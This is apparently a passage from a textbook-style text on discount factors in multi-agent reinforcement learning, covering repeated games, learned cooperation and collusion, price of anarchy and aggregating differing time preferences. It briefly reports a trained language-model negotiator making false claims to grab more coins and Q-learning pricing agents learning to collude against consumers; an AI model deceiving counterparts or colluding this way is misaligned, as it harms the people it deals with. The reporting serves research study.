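- feasible, meaning that the agents can produce them by some mixture of joint actions;
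- individually rational, meaning that each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the others can hold it to in a single round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, that lowest payoff is 1, because an agent can always defect. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that any such combination of payoffs can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the agents are patient enough. The result also requires either that there are only two agents or that the payoffs satisfy "full dimensionality", meaning that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are agents. Full dimensionality makes it possible to punish one agent without giving all the others the same punishment.

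When agents have identical rewards, they can't punish one of their number without punishing themselves, and this can rule out low equilibrium payoffs however patient they are. Suppose three agents each pick left or right, and all get 1 if they all match and 0 if they don't. Two agents can hold the third to 0 by going different ways, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium has an average payoff below 1/4. In every round, at least two agents pick the same direction with a probability of at least 1/2 each, so the third can join them and get 1 with a probability of at least 1/4. If v is the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium, that agent can expect at least 1/4 in this round and an average of at least v afterwards, so v ≥ (1−γ)/4 + γv, which gives v ≥ 1/4.

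The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, and some equilibria are very unfair. Suppose agent 2 always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, while agent 1 cooperates only in the first and fourth of every five rounds. Agent 1 averages 4.2 per round and agent 2 averages 1.2. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. At γ = 0.9, agent 2 refuses, because at the start complying is worth 12.7 and defecting at once is worth 14. At γ = 0.95, complying is worth 24.6 and defecting 24, so greater patience makes the exploitation stable, even though agent 2 would get 60 from mutual cooperation.

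Patience can also make threats credible. The incumbent firm discussed earlier could not credibly threaten a price war, however patient it was, because it faced only one entrant and chose its response once. Now suppose that a new firm decides at each step whether to enter for that step, and that each firm can see what happened before. The incumbent still gets 4 when alone, 2 when it shares the market and −1 when it fights. Firms stay out unless the incumbent has shared before. If a firm does enter, the incumbent can fight, which gives it −1 for that step but keeps later firms out, for a return of −1 + 4γ/(1−γ). If it shares instead, a new firm enters at every later step, and the incumbent's return is 2/(1−γ). The incumbent therefore fights if γ is at least 0.6. The other firms know this, so none enters, and the incumbent keeps its monopoly without fighting.

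The theorem holds for discount factors close enough to 1, but it doesn't specify a threshold. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives conditions under which Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria support exactly the same payoffs whenever the discount factor is above some threshold below 1. Above that threshold, any payoff that a Nash equilibrium supports can also be supported without empty threats.

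### Learners that miss the cooperative equilibrium

The existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't mean that learning agents will find it. Suppose an agent can choose only between grim trigger and always defecting, and its partner plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. Against a grim-trigger partner, grim trigger earns (4γ−2)/(1−γ) more than always defecting. Against a partner that always defects, it loses 1 in the first round. For γ of at least 1/2, grim trigger is therefore the better choice if

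q > (1−γ)/(3γ−1).

For cooperating to earn more than defecting, the partner must play grim trigger more than half the time at γ = 0.6, but only about 6 per cent of the time at γ = 0.9. So patience makes cooperation possible and also easier to reach. But this calculation assumes that some partners already punish defection. If neither agent's behaviour depends on what the other did, defecting earns more at every γ, and both may learn to defect before either has learned to punish.

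Something similar seems to happen with language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several open models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. They labelled the actions A and B to make the game harder for the models to recognise. The agents could see earlier moves, and the discount factor was 0.9, well above the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3. All the models started with average rewards above 1, but ordinary training, in which each agent maximised its own return, drove them towards mutual defection.

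Cooperation can also break down when agents know which round is the last. That probably doesn't explain the result, because Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length.

They then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which rewards an agent for reciprocating. An action's advantage is how much better its return is than a baseline, such as the average over comparable games. Ordinary training makes agent 1's action at step t more or less likely in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

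A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [ the sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) over all earlier steps k ],

where A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the extra term. If agent 1 has been doing well, the term favours actions that help agent 2. If agent 1 has been doing badly, it favours actions that hurt agent 2. The discount factor here also controls how quickly the agent's past treatment stops mattering.

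With this method, the agents averaged a reward of 2.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, close to the 3 for full cooperation. Removing the extra term brought the average back to 1. The trained agents cooperated with one another. Against a partner that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too.

Piche and colleagues also designed a negotiation game, Trust-and-Split, in which two agents exchange messages and divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and the roles vary between rounds. Together they earn the most, an average of 50 each per round, when every coin goes to the agent who values it more. With γ = 0.96, ordinary training produced agents that told the truth about their values but still demanded all the coins, and they earned 27.5. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6.

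In a further test in the same game, an ordinary learner trained against a fixed partner that already reciprocated. The learner could not exploit this partner and learned to cooperate. So ordinary reinforcement learning can find the cooperative best response once its partner punishes defection. The difficulty comes when both agents have to learn reciprocity at the same time. When the fixed partner was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, however, the learner found ways to take more coins, sometimes by making false claims about who should value them more.

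Advantage Alignment needs each agent's advantages during training, so it suits a designer who controls both agents or can see both sets of rewards. It is also unreliable, since two of the eight training runs in each negotiation game ended in greedy play. The experiments by Piche and colleagues show that high patience isn't sufficient for cooperation, but they don't show how much patience helps, because they used only γ = 0.9 and 0.96.

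### Learners that collude

Calvano and colleagues varied the discount factor in a setting where cooperation between the agents harms everyone else. Two simulated firms each used Q-learning to set prices repeatedly. They could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. The main experiments used a discount factor of 0.95, and each experiment had 1,000 separate sessions. A session normally ended once neither firm's best action in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

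The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0 per cent, the competitive level, to 100 per cent, what the firms would earn as a single monopolist. In the main experiment, the firms reached 85 per cent. To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for one period. The other firm cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the punishment made the original cut unprofitable.

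Grim trigger never appeared. Learning agents sometimes try random actions, so under grim trigger one such action would soon have trapped both firms in permanent punishment. Finite punishment requires more patience, but it lets agents return to cooperation after a random action.

The firms' profits fell smoothly as the discount factor was lowered, and at 0.35 they were down to 16 per cent. Even 16 per cent overstates the collusion, because the firms could choose only from a list of prices, and rounding the competitive price up to the next one on the list would give about 12 per cent without any collusion. Grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor is at least about 0.40, but profits began to fall while the discount factor was still well above that.

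When the discount factor was below 0.35, profits rose slightly again, which the theory of punishment can't explain. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the discount factor affected the learning algorithm as well as the incentive to collude. In Q-learning, a lower discount factor gives new rewards more weight relative to old estimates, which can disrupt learning when agents explore a lot. Profits also fell when the discount factor was very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work badly.

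High prices alone don't prove that agents have learned to punish. Calvano and colleagues describe an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) in which Q-learning firms restricted their output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory, although punishment was then impossible. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, studied firms that gave no weight to future profits. Prices were competitive if the firms also calculated what other prices would have earned, but markedly different if they learned only from the price they charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replied that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

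The forced price cuts are good evidence for that reply because they show punishment directly. Profits also stayed low when Calvano and colleagues removed the firms' memory. It is less clear whether real firms would see the same result, because learning took hundreds of thousands of periods or more. Collusion fell with more competitors, although four firms still reached 56 per cent.

### When defection damages a shared environment

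Agents can cooperate without memory if their actions change the state. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which agents share an environment that may collapse if they don't cooperate. *Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024) works through a version with two agents and one-year steps.

While the environment is healthy, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets −2. Each defector also adds one percentage point to the chance that the environment collapses that year. After a collapse, both agents lose a fixed amount each year until the environment recovers, which takes 10,000 years on average.

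If that loss is 6 a year, Barfuss's formulas give three different games depending on γ:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Best choice in a healthy environment |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.965 | Under 28 years | Defect, whatever the other agent does |
| About 0.965 to 0.99 | 28 to 96 years | Do the same as the other agent |
| Above about 0.99 | Over 96 years | Cooperate, whatever the other agent does |

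In the middle range of discount factors, patience makes cooperation possible but not certain, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If an agent's partner defects, the agent expects a collapse within about 100 years anyway, so it gains less by protecting the environment. An agent benefits from cooperating alone only if its discount factor is above 0.99. Cooperation doesn't require the agents to remember anything or punish one another, because the collapse also harms the agent that defects.

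But patience isn't always enough to make agents cooperate. If the yearly loss is less than about 4, no discount factor below 1 makes cooperation the best reply to a defector. The 2020 paper also found conditions in which the dilemma remains even when agents care strongly about the future. The study calculated equilibria and also had agents learn with an actor-critic method, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020).

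Patience also helped agents cooperate in other simulations. In a stag hunt, two agents can catch a stag together or settle for a smaller but safer hare. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* reports that simulated agents preferred the hare at a discount factor of 0.85 and coordinated on the stag at 0.95. In *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems*, simulated users who gave no weight to the future soon exhausted a shared resource. Giving the future more weight prolonged cooperation, but cooperation still broke down near the end of the simulation.

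### Shared impatience and the price of anarchy

Impatience can also make a group inefficient even when nobody breaks an agreement. The usual measure of inefficiency is the price of anarchy, the largest ratio between the best total reward a central planner could arrange and the total reward in an equilibrium. A price of anarchy of 1 would mean that selfish agents get the best total reward in every equilibrium.

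*On the Effect of Time Preferences on the Price of Anarchy* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) calculates the price of anarchy for a large population of agents that repeatedly choose between tasks. Each task has a reward and takes time to complete, and may take longer if more agents choose it. The agents may discount their rewards, but the price of anarchy compares undiscounted rewards per unit of time.

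Without discounting, the price of anarchy is 2. Suppose 100 couriers can choose between quick and ordinary jobs, each paying 1. Ordinary jobs are plentiful and take an hour each. Quick jobs take 36 seconds each, but only 100 are available per hour. If all the couriers queue for quick jobs, each waits about an hour per job, so nobody gains by switching to ordinary jobs. Together they earn 100 an hour. A planner would give all the quick jobs to one courier and ordinary jobs to the other 99, for a total of 199 an hour.

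With exponential discounting, the price of anarchy is infinite at any discount rate. Suppose γ is 0.9 per step, one task gives a reward of 1 after a single step, and another gives a reward of 300,000 after 100 steps. Repeating the short task forever has a discounted return of 9, while repeating the long one has a return of only about 8. All the agents therefore choose the short task and receive an average of 1 per step instead of 3,000. For any γ below 1, we can make the ratio between these averages as large as we like by making the long task longer and its reward larger.

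Li and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy depends only on the type of discounting, not on its parameters. This is true if tasks can take any amount of time. But they also derive a formula for games with a limit on task times, and there the discount factor matters a great deal. If no task can take more than 100 steps, including any waiting, the formula gives

| Discount factor per step | Price of anarchy |
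|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 3,570 |
| 0.99 | 2.72 |
| 0.999 | 2.05 |
| No discounting | 2 |

Patient agents do almost as well as undiscounted ones if their effective horizon is much longer than the longest task. Li and colleagues find that power-law discounting, which includes hyperbolic discounting, has a price of anarchy of 2 whenever the game has a stationary equilibrium.

The infinite price of anarchy is partly a result of discounting rather than a failure of cooperation. In the example with the long task, the agents don't get in one another's way. Their choice is correct by their own discounted returns, and a single agent would make the same one. The loss appears only because the planner counts later rewards in full and the agents don't. This matters to a designer who discounts for convenience but cares about the undiscounted total, while a designer who values early rewards more may see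 no loss.

Discounting can also add equilibria in which agents do hold one another back. Li and colleagues give an example in which a slow, valuable task and a quick, less valuable one use the same limited resource. Without discounting, learning leads everybody to the slow task. With heavy discounting, everybody choosing the slow task is still an equilibrium, but everybody choosing the quick task is a stable equilibrium too, because crowding on the resource makes the slow task take even longer. The total reward when everybody chooses the quick task is only about 1/27 of the total when everybody chooses the slow one. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how many choose each task at the start.

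## Agents that discount at different rates

Most multi-agent models use the same γ for every agent. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the ways agents can differ, leaves discount factors out of its main framework and lists them only among further possibilities. But agents can have good reasons to discount differently. For example, two firms may borrow at different interest rates, or one robot may be due for replacement sooner than another.

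If each agent chooses its own policy, different discount factors barely change the basic definitions. Agent i's value uses its own factor γᵢ, and its best response still solves an ordinary Markov decision process. The existence proof for stationary equilibria still works because it bounds each agent's value separately. But different discount factors change what agents can gain from one another and make it much harder to say which policy is best for a group.

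### Trade across time

Suppose two agents share one unit of reward per step, a patient one with γ = 0.9 and an impatient one with γ = 0.5. We multiply each agent's return by (1−γ) so that receiving the whole unit forever is worth 1 to either agent. If they split the reward in the same proportion at every step, their returns add up to 1.

They can both do better by taking turns. If the impatient agent gets everything for the first three steps and the patient agent gets everything afterwards, their returns are

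1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 and 0.9³ = 0.729.

The total is 1.604, and each agent prefers this arrangement to an equal split, which would give it 0.5. The agents still share only one unit per step, but each unit now goes to the agent that gives that step more weight. The third step has a weight of 0.125 for the impatient agent and 0.081 for the patient one. At the fourth step the weights are 0.063 and 0.073, so switching the reward to the patient agent at that step gives the highest total.

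*Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) studies such trades in two-player repeated games. When players discount equally, the payoffs they can achieve over the whole game are mixtures of the payoffs in a single round. With different discount factors, the set of achievable payoffs is typically larger. *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019) shows that, for suitable discount factors, the players can jointly obtain almost anything that each could get alone in a single round. In the sharing example, if the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.999 and the agents switch after seven steps, their returns are 0.992 and 0.993. Each agent gets nearly the full value of a reward that they share.

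The gain from trade remains when both agents become more patient, as long as their relative patience, measured by the ratio of the logarithms of their discount factors, stays the same. With discount factors of 0.936 and 0.99, the agents should switch after about 34 steps instead of three, and the total is again about 1.605.

However, the agents may not be able to rely on each other to complete the trade. Suppose either agent can walk away at any step and secure 0.2 per step from then on. At the start, both prefer the trade to walking away. But after the third step, the impatient agent has nothing more to gain, so it leaves. Greater patience doesn't help, because receiving zero at every later step is worth less than receiving 0.2 at any discount factor. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many trades fail in equilibrium for this reason, even though they give both agents more than they could secure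 alone.

The agents can fix this plan by letting the impatient one keep 0.2 per step after the switch. Their returns are then 0.9 and 0.583, so they keep most of the gain. Takuo Sugaya later proved a general version of this condition, as Dasgupta and Ghosh recount. As players become very patient while their relative patience stays fixed, the payoffs they can sustain are those from plans that always leave every player with at least as much as it could secure alone.

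People seem to find such trades naturally. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2024) reports experiments with repeated coordination games in which the more impatient players got the higher payoffs first. Even small differences between the players' discount factors reduced coordination failures. In a game like the battle of the sexes, a difference in patience can therefore help players settle on one of several equilibria.

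### Opposed rewards that no longer cancel out

In a zero-sum game, the two agents' returns always sum to zero if they share a discount factor γ, but may not if their discount factors differ. Suppose an impatient agent with γ = 0.5 wins 1 from a patient agent with γ = 0.9 at each of the first three steps, then loses 1 at every later step. Scaled by 1 − γ, the impatient agent's return is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75 and the patient agent's is 0.729 − 0.271 = 0.458. Both returns are positive even though the agents' rewards sum to zero at every step.

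Shapley's method for zero-sum games fails when the agents discount at different rates, because it keeps a single table of values and treats agent 2's return as the negative of agent 1's. In the heads-or-tails game described earlier, agent 2 pays agent 1 one unit whenever their choices match, and play continues only after a match on heads. When both agents have γ = 0.9, each chooses heads 39 per cent of the time, and agent 1's return is 0.607.

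Now suppose agent 2 has γ = 0.5. Having to play another round matters less to its return, so its minimax strategy chooses heads 44 per cent of the time. Agent 1's minimax strategy is the same as before and still guarantees it 0.607. With a common γ, the two minimax strategies would be best responses to each other, but here agent 1 can raise its return to 0.724 by always choosing heads against agent 2's minimax strategy. In the stationary equilibrium, each agent's frequency has to make the other agent indifferent, so the two frequencies are swapped, and agent 1 chooses heads 44 per cent of the time while agent 2 chooses it 39 per cent.

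An agent can still rely on its own minimax guarantee, but it can no longer infer from that guarantee what to expect in equilibrium from an opponent that is also cautious.

The agents can't always benefit from their returns no longer cancelling. If they repeat a one-shot zero-sum game that is fair to both, such as rock-paper-scissors, each can guarantee an average of 0 from any point onwards. For both to gain, the impatient agent would have to win first and lose later. Once only losses remained, it would do better to stop cooperating, so no equilibrium of such a game leaves both agents ahead. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (1999) describes games where cooperation does survive and one player has information that the other lacks. In some of them, both players can do better than the zero-sum result even as they become infinitely patient.

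In some games, giving agents different discount factors doesn't change the Nash equilibria. *A stochastic game framework for patrolling a border* (2022) models a patroller and several smugglers, each with its own discount rate. The equilibria are the same as if everyone had the patroller's rate, so zero-sum algorithms still apply. A game can also stay zero-sum with more than one discount factor if both agents use the factors in the same way. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, report a result by Jerzy Filar and Koos Vrieze for zero-sum games in which both agents use the same combination of two discounted sums. Such a game has a value, and both agents have optimal policies, though these may depend on the step number.

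### One policy for two owners

A single agent may also act for several principals, the people or organisations whose interests it serves. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies how such an agent can maximise total welfare, defined as the sum of the principals' discounted returns.

In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises their earnings to $6 million each in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table shows their returns in millions of dollars.

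| Years before investing | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice wants to invest immediately and Bob never wants to invest, but the best plan for the two together is to wait exactly two years. If they delay the investment from year 0 to year 1, Bob gains 1.67 and Alice loses 0.67. With each further year of delay, Bob's gain shrinks to a third of its previous size and Alice's loss shrinks to two thirds. Bob's gain still exceeds Alice's loss when they delay from year 1 to year 2 (0.56 against 0.44), but not from year 2 to year 3 (0.19 against 0.30).

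This plan requires the agent to count years, because the hotel is in the same state in years 0, 1 and 2. A deterministic stationary policy can only invest immediately or never, for a total of 13 or 13.5. A randomised policy does slightly better, with an expected total of 13.67 if the agent puts off investing with probability 3/4 each year. (Bahmani and colleagues give the probability as 1/4 in their text, but that would yield only 13.25.) The best probability is about 0.81, which yields 13.68, well below 14.11.

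The result also depends on how we scale the returns. Multiplying a single agent's return by (1−γ) never changes its best policy, but when two principals have different discount factors, it changes how much each one counts in the sum. If we scale Alice's and Bob's returns this way before adding them, the best plan is to wait three years instead of two. "Total welfare" is therefore undefined until we decide how to compare the principals' returns.

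Restricting the agent to stationary policies doesn't make its problem easier to solve. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any stationary policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. This holds even for two principals who receive identical rewards. In the proof, some routes reach a state one step later than others. The discount factors make one action better for early arrivals and another better for late ones, but a stationary policy has to treat both alike. Finding the best compromise across all the states amounts to solving a logic problem known to be NP-hard.

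A policy that counts steps can treat early and late arrivals differently. Bahmani and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best such policy in polynomial time, unless some of the discount factors are extremely close together. It has two stages:

- In the distant future, the most patient principal's rewards outweigh everybody else's. The algorithm therefore finds the best policy for that principal and uses the next most patient one to settle ties.
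- It then works backwards through the earlier steps and departs from this long-term policy wherever doing so raises the total.

The second stage is short if the discount factors are far apart, and in the hotel example it covers two years. But for discount factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, Bahmani and colleagues construct a problem that needs 762 steps. For 0.50251 and 0.50249, a similar problem needs 120,324 steps.

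*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* had already shown that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends on the step number at first and becomes stationary later. There may be no stationary policy that comes close to the optimum. Feinberg and Shwartz note that adding the step number to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary discounted one.

The agent also has to remember when it started counting. If it made a new plan every year and treated that year as year 0, it would always decide to wait two more years, so it would never invest and the total would be 13.5.

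### An impossibility theorem

This kind of endless postponement can do far more damage. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example in which an agent chooses between work and play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5, which the agent discounts at γ = 0.5. Work gives a reward of 0.3, discounted at γ = 0.9. Adding the two returns gives

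| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it plays again, and it does the same every day after that. It chooses the best plan each day and ends up following the worst of the four. Each objective has a constant discount factor and is time-consistent by itself, but their sum is not time-consistent.

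Pitis proves that any other way of combining the objectives either has the same problem or gives up something that seems reasonable. The theorem assumes that each objective satisfies the first two of the following axioms and requires the combined preference to satisfy all four.

1. *Expected utility.* The agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better, and small changes in probability don't cause jumps. As in Pitis's 2019 paper, these conditions mean that the agent maximises expected utility.
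2. *Dynamic consistency.* This condition also comes from the 2019 paper: taking an action doesn't change how the agent ranks plans for later.
3. *Pareto indifference.* If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combined preference.
4. *Technical conditions.* The method of combining works for every possible set of individual preferences, and each objective can make a difference to the result.

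By a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, Axioms 1 and 3 imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values, with weights w₁ and w₂ that are the same in every state. The simplest case is adding work and play, as the agent did above.

The contradiction comes from axiom 2. Take two plans that start with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between their values for the two objectives, measured just after that action. Measured just before it, the differences are γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂, because the first reward is the same under both plans. The combined difference before the action is therefore

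w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

But dynamic consistency requires the combined preference to have a single discount factor γ* for that action, as Pitis's earlier theorem showed. The combined difference must therefore also equal

γ*(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

By axiom 4, we can choose preferences and plans for which D₂ is zero and D₁ is not, and then γ* must equal γ₁. If we instead choose them so that D₁ is zero and D₂ is not, γ* must equal γ₂. So the two discount factors have to be equal, but axiom 4 requires the method to work also when they differ.

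Pitis proposes solving this problem by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after one day of play they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned.

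To apply this in reinforcement learning, the designer adds one number per objective to the state. Each step multiplies objective i's number by γᵢ/γ*, where γ* is the discount factor for the combined objective. The designer chooses γ*, and one option is the highest individual discount factor. With γ* = 0.9, the number for work stays at 1, while the number for play falls to 0.56 after one step and 0.31 after two. This takes much less memory than storing the whole history, and an ordinary learning algorithm can treat the enlarged state like any other. If the discount factors are constant, the extra numbers contain the same information as a step counter, so this method also leads to a two-year wait in the hotel example.

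Pitis acknowledges that theorists dispute some of the axioms, including dynamic consistency and parts of expected utility theory, but notes that standard reinforcement learning assumes even more. Harsanyi's theorem also requires all the principals to agree on the probabilities, which real people often don't. The problem would disappear if there were a correct discount factor that everybody ought to use, because the designer could impose it on all the objectives. Pitis leaves open whether such a factor exists.

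### Collective decisions

Economists had found much the same conflict in group decisions. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a household whose two members, Constantine and Patience, have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and choose by adding up their returns. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 exceeds 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15, but a day later they switch to the 10.

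Jackson and Yariv prove that this also happens with rules other than adding returns. They consider any smooth rule for ranking streams of shared rewards that respects unanimity, meaning that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. If the members have different discount factors, a time-consistent rule of this kind must follow a single member's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

Using an average discount factor for the group fails as a compromise, and the following example, adapted from theirs, shows why. For simplicity, one member has γ = 0, the other has γ = 1, and the group uses γ = 0.5.

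| Rewards over three steps | Value at γ = 0 | Value at γ = 1 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 31 | 17 |

Both members prefer the second stream, but a group that discounts at 0.5 would choose the first. The impatient member cares only about the initial reward and the patient member only about the total, and both are larger in the second stream. Only an agent with intermediate patience gives the second stream's lower middle reward enough weight to prefer the first stream.

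Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third member has γ = 0.5, and add a third stream of 12, 4 and 13. The members with γ = 0, 0.5 and 1 value it at 12, 17.25 and 29. Two members then prefer the second stream to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third. The group has no stable choice, and the member with the median discount factor doesn't decide the outcome.

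Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency is too strong because it combines stationarity with time invariance, two of the three properties that Halevy distinguished. A group can be time-consistent without being dictatorial if it gives up time invariance and lets each member's weight shrink by that member's own discount factor. Pitis uses the same method. After one day, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, so they wait for the 15 units as planned.

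The objection also affects how to read Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment, in which people made choices on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But as Millner and Heal point out, each decision was a one-off choice, so the planners never had to decide later whether to continue with an earlier plan. The results are therefore good evidence against stationarity but little evidence about whether the planners would have changed their minds.

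Shrinking weights disadvantage impatient agents. In the hotel example, Bob's weight relative to Alice's halves every year, and after ten years it is less than a thousandth. Millner and Heal argue that this can be fair. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who share an inheritance equally at 60. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent most of her half and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner with constant weights would divide what is left equally again, giving some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would probably think that Ada has already had her share, and a planner with shrinking weights would let Bertha keep her savings.

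The argument is weaker when the people affected change over time. Millner and Heal's other example is a country that must decide in each generation how much of its oil to extract. Later citizens didn't receive the early benefits, so they have little reason to accept an earlier generation's weights and will probably set new ones. An AI system that serves a changing set of users would raise the same question. Pitis likewise argues that present generations shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

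Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting. After each step, the new weight is η times the shrunken weight plus (1−η) times a fresh one, where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the agent keeps its first plan forever, and at η = 0 it starts again at every step. Pitis tests this on a version of the work-and-play problem in which the agent's tastes change over the first ten steps, until it values only occasional play.

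| η | What the agent does | Value by its original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the agent keeps 97 per cent of the value of its original plan and still adapts to its new tastes. It loses little of that value because most of the changes happen in the distant future, which its original preferences discount heavily. But the agent is no longer fully time-consistent, and the designer has to decide how much influence the earlier preferences should keep.

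## Return over a fixed number of steps

A football match lasts 90 minutes, and a stock exchange closes at a set hour. In tasks like these the designer can drop the discount factor and simply add up the rewards until the end. With the steps numbered from 1 to H, the finite-horizon return is

G = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H).

The return over H steps is the sum of the rewards received in those steps, all weighted equally. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the return cannot exceed HR in absolute value, so it is finite without discounting. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) uses this return for a game in which a principal offers contracts to several agents. Each player maximises its expected wealth at the final step, which is its total earnings minus its total payments, without discounting.

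Three other arrangements look similar but pose different problems:

- *An episode that ends when the agents reach a goal.* Its length depends on what the agents do. The state already shows whether the goal has been reached, so the agents don't need a clock.
- *A time limit that exists only in training.* A designer may restart a simulated robot every 1,000 steps to give it varied experience, but want it to keep walking indefinitely in use. Rewards beyond the limit still matter.
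- *A window that slides forward with the agent.* The agent always counts the next H rewards, so its deadline never gets any closer. This is the inconsistent agent that kept postponing its reward, whereas an agent with a fixed deadline is time-consistent.

### Working backwards from the last step

With a fixed deadline, the best action can depend on how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a driver behind a slow queue of cars who earns a reward of 1 for reaching an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves the driver forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.1 it causes a crash that ends the episode.

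Suppose the driver is one slot from the exit. With one step left, overtaking is better because it gives a 0.8 chance of reaching the exit, compared with 0.5 for staying in the queue. With two steps left, staying in the queue first and then overtaking if needed gives a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking from the start gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the driver should wait. The car is in the same place both times, so no stationary policy is optimal in both cases.

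Values therefore need a step number as well as a state. Let Vₕ(s) be the highest expected total from step h onwards, starting in state s. Then

Vₕ(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) ],

and the value after step H is zero. Backward induction solves the last step, where there is no future to consider, then the step before it, and so on back to the start. One pass through the H steps gives the exact answer. Backward induction doesn't require a contraction, because each table depends only on the table for the next step and never on itself. For the same reason, the rewards and transition probabilities may change from step to step.

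An agent that learns from experience can keep a separate table for each step or treat the number of steps remaining as part of the state.

The same procedure works for several agents, with an equilibrium in place of the maximum. Suppose two agents share a machine for two steps. At each step, each agent can run it gently for a reward of 2 or hard for a reward of 3. If either agent runs it hard, the machine breaks after that step and gives both agents nothing.

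At step 2 there is no future to protect, so both run the machine hard and get 3. A working machine is therefore worth 3 to each agent at the start of step 2, and a broken one is worth 0. Adding these values to the rewards at step 1 gives the following totals for agents 1 and 2:

| Step 1 | Agent 2 gentle | Agent 2 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 gentle | 5, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Agent 1 hard | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

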